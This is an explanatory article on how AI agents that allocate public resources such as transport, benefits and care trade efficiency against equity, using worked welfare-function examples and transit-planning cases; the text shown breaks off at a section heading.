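# How AI agents allocating scarce public resources should trade off efficiency and equity

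## What does it mean for an AI agent to allocate a public resource?

Allocating a public resource means deciding who gets a limited good or service, how much they get and how soon. Public bodies do this every day with bus services, benefit claims, social housing and hospital treatment, and they have begun to hand parts of the work to AI agents. Allocation was difficult long before AI because the option that produces the most total benefit often leaves some people with little or nothing. Somebody has to decide how much total benefit to give up for a fairer result, and if a public body delegates allocation to an AI agent without making that decision, the agent ends up making it.

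Take an imaginary dial-a-ride service with two vans, each on the road for eight hours a day. For tomorrow it has 48 requests from the town, which take a van 20 minutes each, and 10 from outlying villages, which take an hour each. The manager tells an AI agent to "schedule the vans efficiently". All the requests together need 26 van-hours and the service has 16, so some people will not get a ride. Suppose that 12 of the town requests and 4 of the village requests are for medical appointments, and that the villages have no bus. The agent could produce any of these schedules:

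| What comes first | Town trips | Village trips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest number of trips | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Medical appointments, then the largest number of trips | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Roughly the same proportion of requests from each place | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| People with no other public transport | 18 | 10 | 28 |

An agent that takes "efficiently" to mean the most trips will refuse every villager, and the manager may not notice, because the schedule looks full and the trip count is high. An agent that counts passenger-kilometres instead would fill the village requests first. If the service can make either three town trips of 4 kilometres or one village trip of 25 kilometres in an hour, the town trips yield 12 passenger-kilometres and the village trip yields 25.

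The principal is the person or body that an agent acts for and that may set its priorities, here the manager or the authority that employs the manager. Efficiency is the total benefit obtained from a given amount of a resource, in a stated unit such as trips or healthy years of life. Equity is fairness in the distribution of benefit, and people mean at least three different things by it. Equal shares would give town and village residents the same chance of a ride. Shares by need depend on the purpose of the ride, so a dialysis patient in town goes ahead of a shopper from a village. Priority to the worst off puts villagers without a bus first, whatever the purpose of their trip, because they were worse off before the van arrived. These three conflict with one another and with efficiency, so telling the agent to be fair would have helped it little more than telling it to be efficient did.

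The manager's instruction leaves a specification gap, which is a choice that an agent must make to finish its task but that its instructions do not settle. Any schedule the agent produces will favour somebody.

### Formulas, objectives and instructions in prose

Software allocated public resources long before language models existed, but the older systems fix the trade-off between efficiency and equity in a scoring rule. This is a formula that turns facts about a person into a number, which then sets a rank or an amount. Arkansas used one to set home-care benefits under Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued the state, says in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* that thousands of residents lost hours of care. He found that officials had not projected the size of the cuts, and that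 for more than a year and a half nobody on the staff could explain how the algorithm worked. The formula was still the state's allocation policy, and a patient outsider could work out what it was.

An optimiser searches possible allocations for the one that does best on a written objective, within written constraints. For the vans, someone might write "maximise trips, with at least four to the villages". That minimum of four is then the policy, and anyone can work out how many people in town lose a trip because of it, since each village trip uses an hour that would have served three of them.

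A language model agent is a system built on a large language model that carries out a task in several steps, with tools and limited supervision. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues use a similar definition in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, and stress that such a system can take several consequential actions before a human notices. The agent takes its instructions in ordinary prose, so the trade-off between efficiency and equity may not be written down anywhere until it acts, and a differently worded request could produce a different trade-off. Better tools don't help much. A capable agent given the van task might well write and run a small optimiser, which would be good practice, but it would also have written the optimiser's objective.

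### What agencies have deployed by late 2026

Most known public-sector uses of AI assist caseworkers, and few if any language model agents have final authority over who gets what. The best evidence comes from the United States, where Code for America, a civic technology nonprofit, assessed all 50 states and Washington, D.C., in its *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (April 2026). It found that many deployments are still limited to narrow uses such as fraud detection, document processing and customer service chat. It placed 26 of the 51 jurisdictions in its lowest tier for bringing AI into routine operation, and none in its highest.

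Agents in the stricter sense are rarer. Eight states reported having some agentic AI in production, according to *Beyond Generation*, a March 2026 report from NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers. NASCIO expects states to move through five phases. In the fourth, an agent may guide a citizen's application from intake to decision, while humans handle exceptions and keep final authority. In the fifth, agents start work unasked, for example by spotting a backlog and reassigning cases. The Texas Department of Transportation is already testing an agent for related work, assigning cases and balancing workloads in its complaint system.

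In May 2026, Code for America and the AI company Anthropic announced a pilot for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food-assistance programme formerly known as food stamps. It shows the usual division of labour between AI tool and caseworker. A caseworker types in a question, such as how a change in a client's income affects the benefit, and a tool built on Anthropic's Claude returns a plain-language answer with cited sources and suggested next steps. The caseworker gets "clarity on policy, not a decision on overall eligibility", Code for America's Jana Rhyu said in GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026). The partners also plan tasks closer to the eligibility decision, including reviewing eligibility documents and drafting messages to recipients, according to StateScoop's *Code For America partners with Anthropic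 on AI tools for SNAP caseworkers* (2026).

In June 2026 Axios reported on similar projects. Some states were introducing chatbots to answer Medicaid recipients' questions about eligibility, New Hampshire was working with Google's Gemini to streamline the start of unemployment claims, and Florida lawmakers had put money in the 2027 budget for an AI system to check SNAP eligibility. By 30 November, when Marketplace published *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026), using AI to check for errors in food assistance had become a trend, driven partly by new federal penalties for payment errors.

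Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* describes tools that check SNAP cases for errors in Michigan, Nevada, and West Virginia. Michigan's tool looks for inconsistencies before a worker approves a case, and it completed 17,500 reviews in three months. Nevada spent about $1 million on software that gives potential errors a risk score, and West Virginia has bought the same product. Officials in all three states say the systems help caseworkers, who still make the decisions.

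It is not always clear what kind of systems these are. Nevada's risk scores appear to come from a scoring rule. Michigan told Michigan Advance that its case reader runs on Google Vertex AI, a platform used for both generative AI and conventional machine learning. Kansas may be an exception to the assist-only pattern. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) relays a report that machines now handle "auto-adjudication" at the state's labour department, while staff take the cases that require judgment. That could easily mean fixed rules applied to simple claims, and nothing in the account suggests a language model.

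Staff cuts may make human review harder to maintain. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas wanted agents to have minimal privileges, and he was talking about IT work rather than benefit decisions, but benefit offices are short of staff too.

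### Allocation by small decisions

An AI agent can also allocate a public resource without having final authority over decisions. A caseworker's time is scarce, and software that decides where that time goes is allocating it, even if a human signs every decision.

The order in which a caseworker handles applications is the plainest example. Suppose five are waiting. Four take half an hour each, and the fifth, from a household with three part-time jobs, takes four hours. If the caseworker does the short ones first, applicants wait an average of 2.2 hours for an answer. If the long one comes first, the average rises to 5 hours. An agent told to cut average waiting times will therefore send complicated households to the back, and they may stay there as new simple applications arrive, even though nobody has denied them anything.

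Nevada's risk scores set an order of this sort, since workers use them to pick the cases most likely to contain mistakes. Michigan's chief operating officer for health and human services reportedly told state senators that the state's tool would "scan every single case" and target those "most likely for fraud", according to a July public records request from the ACLU of Michigan (2026), a civil liberties group. SNAP payment errors include underpayments, so extra scrutiny can bring a family more money, but a mistaken flag can mean more paperwork and a longer wait. Nevada says its system has caused no wrongful denials or delays. Blake notes that Michigan has not disclosed how often its tool flags a case incorrectly. Without that figure, it is hard to say how much the scrutiny burdens people who did nothing wrong.

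When an application is missing a document, an agent that handles correspondence has to choose which applicants to remind, how often, and whether to phone when an email goes unanswered. Applicants who do not reply may lose a benefit they qualify for. Recent losses of SNAP benefits, though unrelated to AI, give some idea of the stakes. Scripps News' *Trump-backed SNAP changes lead to sharp cuts in food assistance* (2026) attributes the loss of benefits by millions of people to administrative backlogs as well as to new work rules and stricter checks. ProPublica reported that more than 400,000 people in Arizona, nearly 47% of the state's participants, lost benefits after July 2025 while an underfunded agency put the new rules into effect. The next largest decline, in Florida, was under 16%. The federal law was the same in both states, which suggests that administration mattered a good deal, although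 these figures cannot separate its effect from those of state policy or changes in who qualified.

A summary can also affect who receives a resource, because the person who decides may read nothing else. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) used the records of 617 older people from a London local authority to test summaries for gender bias. Rickman made a second version of each record that differed only in the person's gender and had language models summarise both, so any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model. Meta's Llama 3 showed none. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often. Since councils allocate care by need, a woman whose summary understates her condition could receive less of it. The study measured wording and did not track care decisions,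 and both models date from 2024, so its figures should not be assumed to hold for current systems. Omissions in a newer model's summaries could still affect who receives care, however, and because the two models in the study differed, an agency has to test the one it plans to use.

Rystrøm and colleagues call choices about what to include and how to present it "discretionary micro-decisions" and regard them as inherent in this kind of work. An agency has little information about how a given agent makes them. The researchers screened 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks, the standard test sets for such systems, looking for realistic, connected public-sector tasks and measures of cost and fairness. No benchmark met all their criteria.

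### Surges in requests

Members of the public use AI too, which changes how much demand there is to ration. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for AI-enabled surges in the number or complexity of requests to government that strained the service. They scanned 12 countries and considered 2,288 candidate services. A case counted only if there was a plausible mechanism, evidence of changed demand, and a public statement by officials or a reputable third party attributing the change to AI.

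An August 2026 study lists 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. In 69% of them, government officials asserted that AI was involved. In 87%, people used language models to produce legally sophisticated text cheaply, then mostly submitted it by hand. Some German social courts saw caseloads rise 55% in 2025 and largely blamed AI-generated claims, and some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. The study makes no causal claim. Only 25 cases include yearly volumes, and some of the increases it charts began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. The collection is good evidence that officials in many places believe AI is increasing the volume of submissions they receive, but weaker evidence of how much of the increase AI caused.

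How governments respond is an allocation decision, even when they treat it only as a way to manage demand. The quickest remedies add friction, such as fees, caps on requests or compulsory in-person appointments, and governments had used friction in 17% of the cases. Australia, for instance, considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. These measures tend to shorten the queue, but they deter poorer and less digitally literate people most. Many jurisdictions forbid fees for welfare applications, for this or other reasons. The alternatives are to redesign the service, which can take years, or to process more requests with AI. Governments had introduced AI tools in 25% of the cases, nearly always for a single step, and Schmitz and colleagues say that more comprehensive use of agents in processing "lacks precedent".

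Making applications easier also improves equity, at least for people who were entitled to help all along but gave up on the forms. But many services plan on the assumption that only some of those entitled will apply. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, ties its benefit budgets to past take-up. Difficult paperwork is already part of how such services ration help, though no principal would want to state that rule openly. If agents make the paperwork easy, the agency will have to find more money, add a new obstacle, or state who comes first.

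## How can efficiency and equity be measured against each other?

An authority can express who should get priority, and how strongly, as a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's benefit into one score. The formula determines how much total benefit the authority will give up for a fairer distribution. Many such functions exist. *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) surveys 19 criteria and finds no generally accepted way to express fairness mathematically.

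A hypothetical case makes the main formulas easier to compare. An authority has 100 van-hours a week to divide between two districts with equal populations. District A is compact, and a van there completes 10 trips an hour. District B is spread out, and a van there completes only 4. Both districts want more trips than the vans can supply. Moving one van-hour from A to B therefore loses 10 trips in A and gains 4 in B, or 2.5 trips lost for each one gained. The authority uses a welfare function to decide whether to accept this ratio, which results from the districts' geography.

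### From the largest total to the highest minimum

The utilitarian sum is everyone's benefit added together. Maximizing it means giving all 100 hours to A, because each hour produces more trips there than in B. A gets 1,000 trips and B gets none.

Maximin ranks allocations by how much the worst-off party benefits. Here the best allocation gives both districts the same number of trips, because whenever one district has fewer, moving hours to it raises the minimum. Each trip takes a tenth of an hour in A and a quarter of an hour in B, so each district gets 100 ÷ (1/10 + 1/4), or about 286 trips. B needs about 71 of the 100 hours.

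Like maximin, leximin first raises the worst-off as far as possible. It then does the same for the second worst-off, the third, and so on. The two rules can differ when the worst-off cannot use any more. Suppose residents of B wanted only 100 trips, which take 25 hours. Under maximin, giving A and B 100 trips each would be as good as any other plan, even though it would leave 65 van-hours idle. Under leximin, the remaining 75 hours go to A, which gets 750 trips.

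The Nash product multiplies the benefits instead of adding them. John Nash derived it in 1950 as the solution to a bargaining problem. If A gets h hours, the product is 10h × 4(100 − h), which is largest when h is 50, giving A 500 trips and B 200. The split would be 50 hours each whatever the yields were, because they only scale the product.

The Nash product is zero if anyone gets nothing. This protects people from complete exclusion, but it means the product cannot rank outcomes when there are too few indivisible goods for everyone. With five homes and fifty applicants, every outcome scores zero. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) avoids this by scoring each person's chance of receiving the resource, multiplied by their expected benefit from it, before anyone knows who will get it. The paper also drops the assumption that the allocator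 knows the yields in advance. This is closer to real services, where an agency may have to send a van to a district to learn how many trips it can complete there.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is the sum of the differences in benefit between every pair of recipients, divided by the number of recipients times the total benefit. For two recipients with 500 and 200 trips, it is 300 ÷ (2 × 700), or 0.21. With only two recipients it cannot exceed 0.5, even if one has everything, so these figures look low beside the Gini coefficients that statisticians publish for national incomes.

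### What α does

Alpha-fairness joins the sum, the Nash product and maximin into a single family with one adjustable number, α, which can be zero or more. The allocator maximises the sum, over all recipients, of

u^(1−α) / (1−α)

where u is a recipient's benefit. At α = 0 this is the plain utilitarian sum. At α = 1 the expression is undefined and the logarithm of u takes its place, which gives the same answer as the Nash product. As α grows without limit, the result approaches maximin. Network engineers use the formula to share out bandwidth, and *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) adapts it as a training objective for groups of learning agents.

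An extra trip for a district that already has u trips adds u^(−α) to the score. With α = 0, every extra trip adds the same amount. With α = 1, an extra trip adds twice as much in a district that has half as many trips as another, and with α = 2 it adds four times as much.

The best division is the one where the next hour would add the same amount to the score in either district. That condition is

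10 × (10 × hours in A)^(−α) = 4 × (4 × hours in B)^(−α)

and it follows that each district's hours are proportional to its yield raised to the power (1−α)/α. For the two districts the results are:

| α | Hours in A | Trips in A | Trips in B | Total trips | Gini | Share of trips given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 71 | 714 | 114 | 829 | 0.36 | 17% |
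| 1 | 50 | 500 | 200 | 700 | 0.21 | 30% |
| 2 | 39 | 387 | 245 | 632 | 0.11 | 37% |
| Very large | 29 | 286 | 286 | 571 | 0 | 43% |

Two of these rows could be called equal shares. At α = 1 the authority puts the same resources into each district, because both get equal van-hours. At very large α the districts get equal trips, so residents of both receive the same service. Either allocation fits an instruction to "treat both districts equally", but choosing one over the other shifts 21 van-hours a week between the districts. At α = 2, which lies between these cases, B gets more hours than A but still has fewer trips.

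*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) expresses α as an exchange rate, in which one more unit for the worse-off party makes up for a loss of (u_A/u_B)^α units to the better-off one. In the van example, each extra trip in B means 2.5 fewer in A, so hours move to B until the exchange rate falls to 2.5. At that point A has 6.25 times as many trips as B if α = 0.5, 2.5 times as many if α = 1, and about 1.6 times as many if α = 2. This is some help, but Chen and Hooker still object that α has no apparent meaning outside the formula and that nobody can easily say which value suits a given application. Few officials will have a view on whether α should be 1 or 2, but most could say whether they prefer 500 trips in A and 200 in B, which is the result for α = 1, or 387 and 245, the result for α = 2.

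High values of α also have a property that Chen and Hooker count as an anomaly, which is that an equal split can be no better than one where a single party has arbitrarily more. At α = 1, 200 trips in each district score the same as 1,000 in one and 40 in the other, or 10,000 and 4, because the product is always 40,000. A large enough gain to the better-off district can thus make up for almost any loss to the worse-off one. At α = 2, no gain to one district, however large, could make up for the other falling below 100 trips.

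### The price of fairness

*On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) defines the price of fairness as the fraction of the largest possible total that is lost under a fair allocation. The last column of the table shows this figure, which is 43% for maximin. The paper also defines the price of efficiency as the fraction by which the worst-off party falls short of the highest minimum available. Equal hours leave B with 200 trips when it could have had 286, a shortfall of 30%. The utilitarian sum leaves B with nothing, so its price of efficiency is 100%.

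Maximin can reduce total trips by far more than 43%, because it doesn't limit how much the easier-to-reach districts can lose. If we add a third district so remote that a van completes one trip every two hours, maximin gives each district about 43 trips, and the remote one uses 85 of the 100 hours. The total falls to 128 trips, out of a possible 1,000.

Bertsimas and colleagues proved limits on how much efficiency fairness can sacrifice when every party could get the same maximum from having the whole resource. Under maximin, the worst possible price of fairness is 11% for two parties, 36% for four and 82% for twenty. (The van example can exceed 11% because its maximums are unequal, with A able to have 1,000 trips and B at most 400.) The worst case grows with the number of recipients, which is discouraging for a public service with thousands of them.

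With real data, the loss in efficiency can be much smaller. Bertsimas and colleagues took data for four airlines and about 4,000 flights, on two days when bad weather had cut capacity, and calculated how a central planner could have reassigned the slots. They measured each airline's benefit as the minutes of delay it would save compared with the existing rule, which follows the original schedule. For 13 May 2005, the plan with the largest total saved 4,230 minutes, but one airline saved none. Maximin saved 3,870 minutes, shared equally, which was 8.5% less. With α = 2, the total was 7.6% below the largest, and the worst-off airline still got about 96% of what maximin would have given it. The airlines did not fly these schedules, but the calculation shows that accepting a slightly smaller total can sometimes keep a party from getting nothing.

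An official can also choose α without interpreting it, by stating how much of the total the service may lose. The allocator then makes the result as fair as it can within that limit. If the van authority will give up at most a fifth of its trips, the allocator provides 667 trips in A and 133 in B, which corresponds to an α of about 0.57.

Someone still has to decide which data to use when calculating the loss. Airlines would disagree over which past days to include, so Bertsimas and colleagues recommend choosing α from the worst-case limits, before anyone knows who will gain. But this method is too cautious. On the flight-delay data, a manager willing to accept a 20% loss could have used full maximin, but would have chosen a much lower α based on the worst-case limits.

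### The unit of benefit

All these calculations need a unit, and choosing one is a value judgement. In the flight study, when Bertsimas and colleagues counted delay to passengers instead of delay to flights, the share of the total saving lost by choosing maximin rose from 8.5% to 31% for the same day in May. The plan with the largest total saving now saved nothing for two airlines, including one that had saved 990 minutes when flights were counted. The two airlines that gained carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight, so a minute saved on one of their flights counted for more.

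Counting van trips treats a ride to dialysis as equal to a ride to the shops. Suppose one in ten trips in A and three in four in B are medical, and the authority decides to count a medical trip as five others. That weight is a value judgment, which no survey of roads or passengers could supply. With that weight, an hour in A, which provides ten trips, is worth 14 points, and an hour in B, which provides four, is worth 16. Maximizing the utilitarian sum now puts all 100 hours in B, which previously got none.

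Changing the unit can make the measured trade-off disappear. Suppose the authority measures each district's trips as a percentage of what that district would get with all the vans. An hour then adds one percentage point in either district, so every division that uses all the hours has the same total, and an equal division is the fairest. Economists call the rule that gives everyone the largest equal percentage the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. By this measure, the authority loses no efficiency by dividing the hours equally, although it still provides 300 fewer trips than it could.

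The authority must also decide whether to count only what it hands out or everything people have. If an ordinary bus already provides 300 trips in A and the authority counts them, maximizing the Nash product gives A 35 van-hours instead of 50. Neither method is a mistake, but the first divides the van service equally, while the second gives priority to people who lack transport.

### When nothing has to be given up

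The efficiency-equity frontier is the set of allocations in which improving either efficiency or equity would reduce the other. In the van example, with equity measured by the number of trips in the worse-off district, the frontier runs from 1,000 trips in A and none in B to 286 in each. Transit planners call the choice between these two ends ridership versus coverage. An allocation can use every hour and still miss the frontier. If B had 90 hours, it would get 360 trips and A only 100, so both the total and the minimum would be lower than with equal trips.

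Many real allocations probably lie inside the frontier. Suppose poor scheduling leaves the vans idle for 30 of their 100 hours, and the districts share the other 70 equally. A gets 350 trips and B gets 140. Better scheduling could raise these to 387 and 245, giving both districts more trips and narrowing the gap between them. The agency can postpone the debate over α until it has fixed the schedule.

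According to *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022), an alpha-fair allocation is always Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could have more without somebody else having less. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* (2024) describes how raising α moves the result along part of the Pareto boundary, from the utilitarian solution to maximin. The guarantee holds only for the options the allocator was given. If those options leave out the idle hours, the allocator will divide the remaining 70 efficiently, but the idle hours will still go unused.

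The trade-off also disappears when the worst-off people gain the most from the resource. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen, Hooker and Leben, 2024) models a case like university admissions, where some talented applicants come from a disadvantaged group. Members of that group gain between 0.2 and 1 unit from a place, spread evenly across that range, and everyone else gains between 0.5 and 0.8. A quarter of the disadvantaged group would therefore gain more than anybody outside it. If there are only enough places for that quarter, maximizing the total gain and giving priority to the worst off select the same people. With more places, the two approaches conflict again because the next disadvantaged applicants would gain less than some applicants outside the group.

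If recipients are alike in what they gain and what they use, an allocation can also be fair without lowering the total benefit. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues, 2024) proves that when an allocator makes repeated decisions about such recipients, a rule that treats them alike and produces the largest total is also the fairest available. A similar result can hold when demand is uncertain. *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand* (2019) works through a case with two groups in which the allocation that uses the most of the resource is also perfectly fair by the paper's measure.

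More often, the trade-off merely shrinks. If residents of A wanted only 600 trips, 60 hours would cover them, and the other 40 hours would go to B even if the goal were the utilitarian one of maximizing total trips. The largest possible total would then be 760 trips, and the share of trips lost by choosing maximin would drop from 43% to 25%.

### Equality is not the same as fairness

Telling an agent to keep the Gini coefficient low is a poor substitute for giving it a welfare function, because the coefficient doesn't measure how much anybody has. It is zero if each district gets 286 trips, but it is also zero if each gets ten and the vans stay parked for the rest of the week.

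Lowering the Gini coefficient can harm the people it is meant to help. Bertsimas and colleagues give a three-party example, restated here in trips. One plan provides 500, 500 and 800 trips, and another provides 450, 550 and 720. The second has a lower Gini, about 0.105 against 0.111, although it provides fewer trips in total and leaves the worst-off party with less. Other common inequality measures, including the standard deviation, are also lower for the second plan.

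The deeper objection is that equality and fairness are different ideas. Chen and Hooker cite the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that having enough matters morally and that having the same as others does not matter in itself. On this view, if 200 trips met every need in B, people there would have no complaint about the 500 in A.

Chen and Hooker object that equality measures give no particular priority to the disadvantaged. Suppose four districts have 100, 200, 900 and 1,000 trips. Moving 50 trips from the second district to the first lowers the Gini from 0.386 to 0.375. Moving 50 trips from the richest district to the next richest lowers it by the same amount but helps no one who is short of transport. Alpha-fairness with α = 1 favors the first transfer, which raises the Nash product by 12.5%, over the second, which raises it by 0.3%.

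Combining the Gini with the total does not fully solve the problem. One formula, which Chen and Hooker attribute to Eisenhandler and Tzur, multiplies total benefit by one minus the Gini. For the vans, sending everything to A scores 500, equal hours score 550 and equal trips score 571, so equal trips win. But if a modest change in traffic reduced a van in B from 4 trips an hour to 3, equal trips would score 462, less than the 500 for sending everything to A, and B would get nothing. With α = 0.5, the same change would reduce B's hours from 29 to 23. Tu and colleagues use a generalised Gini function, which gives more weight to recipients who rank lower. It can jump in the same way when shifting resources trades one recipient's benefit for another's at a constant rate.

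Checks for equal approval rates between groups are common in work on AI fairness, but they don't measure how approval affects people. Chen and colleagues model lending in which a third of a disadvantaged group would be worse off with a loan, because they would fail to repay it and lose their homes. If the lender approves 80% of applicants in every group, about 13% of the disadvantaged group will get a loan that harms them.

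Equality measures are still useful where an even distribution is itself the aim, as when people share a burden, but somebody has to decide who should be equal to whom. *Decision-support systems for ambulatory care, including pandemic requirements* describes the planning of out-of-hours duty for German pharmacies. Rural pharmacies have to serve more often because there are few of them and residents need one within reach. Giving every pharmacy the same number of duties would therefore have created many unnecessary duties in the cities. The regional chamber of pharmacists considered a plan fair if pharmacies within the same municipality did roughly the same number.

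## How do transit agencies choose between ridership and coverage?

Transit agencies face the same choice as the authority with two van districts whenever they redraw a bus map, and they rarely use a welfare function to make it. Jarrett Walker, a consultant who redesigns bus networks, describes it as a choice between ridership, which means putting buses where the most people will ride them, and coverage, which means spreading them out so that everyone has some service, even where few people will use it.

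Ridership measures efficiency in boardings, while coverage includes several forms of equity. In *Basics*, on his blog Human Transit, Walker lists four reasons for coverage: some service for everyone wherever they live, a lifeline for people who cannot drive, access for people with severe needs, and a route in every municipality or electoral district. The first and last call for equal shares, among residents and among districts respectively. The second comes close to priority for the worst off, and the third calls for shares based on need. An agent told to "protect coverage" would still have to choose between a route past the dialysis clinic and a route to a suburb that pays its taxes and has no bus.

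### One fleet, two goals

Suppose an agency has 20 buses and ten possible routes, each of which takes an hour to drive out and back. Two run along busy streets, and the other eight go to quiet neighbourhoods.

| Plan | Two busy routes | Eight quiet routes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything for ridership | A bus every 6 minutes | No bus |
| 60% for ridership, 40% for coverage | A bus every 10 minutes | A bus every hour |
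| The same service on every route | A bus every 30 minutes | A bus every 30 minutes |

People who turn up without checking the timetable wait, on average, half the time between buses. On the busy routes, that is 3 minutes under the first plan and 15 under the last, which is long enough that many of them will go back to driving. Better scheduling might free a bus or two, but after that, every bus added to a quiet route has to be taken from a busy one.

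Walker (2012), in *Ridership or Coverage?*, notes that a ridership network may still serve a low-density area through a large park-and-ride nearby, where residents gather at one stop. This is little use to anyone who cannot drive to the park-and-ride.

A nearly empty bus is a failure only if the agency runs it for ridership rather than coverage. Walker wrote in 2008 that the social benefits of transit tend to depend on "the severity of need among certain population groups" rather than on how many people ride (quoted in Streetsblog SF, 2013). An agent that ranked all ten routes by boardings per hour and cut from the bottom would remove the coverage routes first, and its report would show productivity rising with each cut.

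### Setting the percentage

Walker proposes that the agency decide what percentage of its service goes to each goal. Human Transit uses the example of 60% for ridership and 40% for coverage. He wants the agency to decide this in public, before anyone draws routes. He gives the decision to the board rather than the planners because "There is no technical answer." Planners can then design the best network for each share and judge each route by the goal it serves.

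A percentage is easier to debate than the α of a welfare function, but it only sets how the agency divides its service and doesn't determine how many trips passengers take. In the example of the two van districts, reserving 40% of the hours for the spread-out district would reduce total trips by 24%. With different geography, the same 40% could reduce trips far more or hardly at all, so a board needs an estimate of the lost ridership before it votes.

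The percentage also doesn't determine who gets the coverage service. According to Strong Towns' *The Transit Tradeoff No City Can Escape*, Des Moines, where Walker's firm is helping to rethink the network, must cut service by 10%. If the imaginary agency lost 10% of its fleet and kept its 60/40 split, it would have about seven buses for eight quiet neighbourhoods. It could drop one neighbourhood or make two share a bus that comes every two hours, and the board's policy would not determine which.

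Some critics would put ridership first. According to Planetizen's *Where Ridership-Only Service Design Comes Up Short*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias has argued that this is the only way to control American transit costs, because an agency with one clear target would learn over time what attracts riders. He could well be right about how organisations learn, but that does not help people who lose their only bus in the meantime.

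Coverage is also limited politically, because passengers on busy routes help pay for quiet ones. Martínez Mori and Toriello (2026), in *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities*, illustrate this with three riders who each pay a $1 fare and an agency with no other income. Two of them live and work downtown and can use either of two lines. The third travels between distant suburbs and can use only the long A line. To add numbers to their example, suppose that a dollar buys one bus an hour on the A line or three on the short B line. If the agency spends all $3 on the A line, everyone gets three buses an hour. But the downtown riders could leave and use their $2 to run six buses an hour on the B line. To keep them, the agency must spend at least $1.50 on the B line. That leaves the suburban rider with at most one and a half buses an hour, which is still more than the one that rider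 could pay for alone.

Real agencies have subsidies, and passengers seldom set up a rival bus line. But Martínez Mori and Toriello note that some universities run their own shuttles, and that transit-funding referendums failed in Nashville and Atlanta. A board that sets the coverage share too high may end up with a smaller budget to divide.

### Houston's new network

Houston's transit agency, METRO, replaced its bus network practically overnight in August 2015. Its planners had started from a blank sheet and held a policy discussion on ridership and coverage, according to NACTO, an association of city transport officials. METRO then chose to shift service hours towards ridership. The old network sent buses downtown, while the new one was closer to a grid and had a lot more night and weekend service.

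METRO expected to pay for most of this by removing waste. It planned to cut routes that ran within a quarter or half a mile of each other and to send fewer buses through downtown. According to a case study from the CDC, the US public health agency, forecasts before the launch were that 94% of riders would be able to board at their current stop and that ridership would grow by 20% within a few years.

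Even so, critics objected that poor residents in the north-east of the city were losing too much service. The board responded by adding 4%, or about $12 million, to the budget for local routes, the Texas Tribune (2016) reported. So in the best-known American case of a board choosing ridership, the board made the choice easier by adding money, which an agent working within a fixed budget could not do.

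After a year, bus ridership was up 1.2%, according to Streetsblog USA's *A Year After Houston's Bus Network Redesign, Ridership Is Up* (2016). Government Technology's *Houston Bus Ridership Increases After its Simplified Redesign* (2016) reports a larger rise of 6.8%, or 4.5 million boardings, for local buses and light rail together. METRO had opened new light rail the same year, so the combined figure is weak evidence about the buses. A small rise may count as a success because bus ridership had been falling for years before the redesign, but it was far below 20%.

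### How hard is it to find a fair network?

Once a board has chosen its priorities, planners have to find the network that serves them best. Bullinger, Elkind and Köck (2026), in *Fair and Efficient Investment in Public Transportation*, studied how difficult that search is in a deliberately simple model. Each traveller takes the fastest route between two fixed points. The planner can speed up a limited number of links, for instance with an express bus, and every upgrade cuts its link's travel time by the same proportion. The utilitarian goal is to minimise total travel time. The egalitarian goal is to minimise the longest travel time any traveller faces, which is maximin applied to travel times.

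Bullinger and colleagues proved that the natural approach of making the most useful upgrade first, then the next most useful, can fail badly under either goal. In a rough version of their counterexample, a planner can make ten upgrades, each of which halves the time on a one-minute link. Eleven travellers each have a private route that takes 11 minutes. They could also share a motorway, which takes 13 minutes including the roads on and off it. Upgrading one link of the motorway helps nobody, because the trip would still take 12.5 minutes. The step-by-step planner therefore uses all ten upgrades on private routes, which saves ten travellers half a minute each and cuts the total from 121 minutes to 116. Upgrading ten motorway links instead would have cut everyone's trip to 8 minutes, for a total of 88. The step-by-step plan is worse for every traveller, so no view about fairness could justify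 it.

Finding the best plan reliably is much harder. Bullinger and colleagues give an efficient method for one traveller and another for two. Their method for larger groups quickly becomes much slower as travellers are added, although it does better if everyone is heading for the same hub. For an unlimited number of travellers, the problem is NP-complete under both goals, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

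Minimizing the longest trip and minimizing total travel time differ when the planner will accept an approximate answer. If upgrades halve travel times, doing nothing leaves the longest trip at most twice the best achievable. No fast algorithm can guarantee less than 1.5 times the best, unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. No one knows whether total travel time has a similar limit, except in the extreme case where an upgrade cuts a link's travel time to zero. One person's long trip can determine the egalitarian score, even though it hardly affects a total over thousands of people.

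These are worst cases, and Bullinger and colleagues did not test a real network, where the search may be easier. Their egalitarian goal is also quite different from what Walker means by coverage. In their model, the worst-off traveller is whoever has the longest trip, who might be a prosperous commuter from a distant suburb. The model also leaves out people who stay at home because they have no bus.

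### The civil rights test

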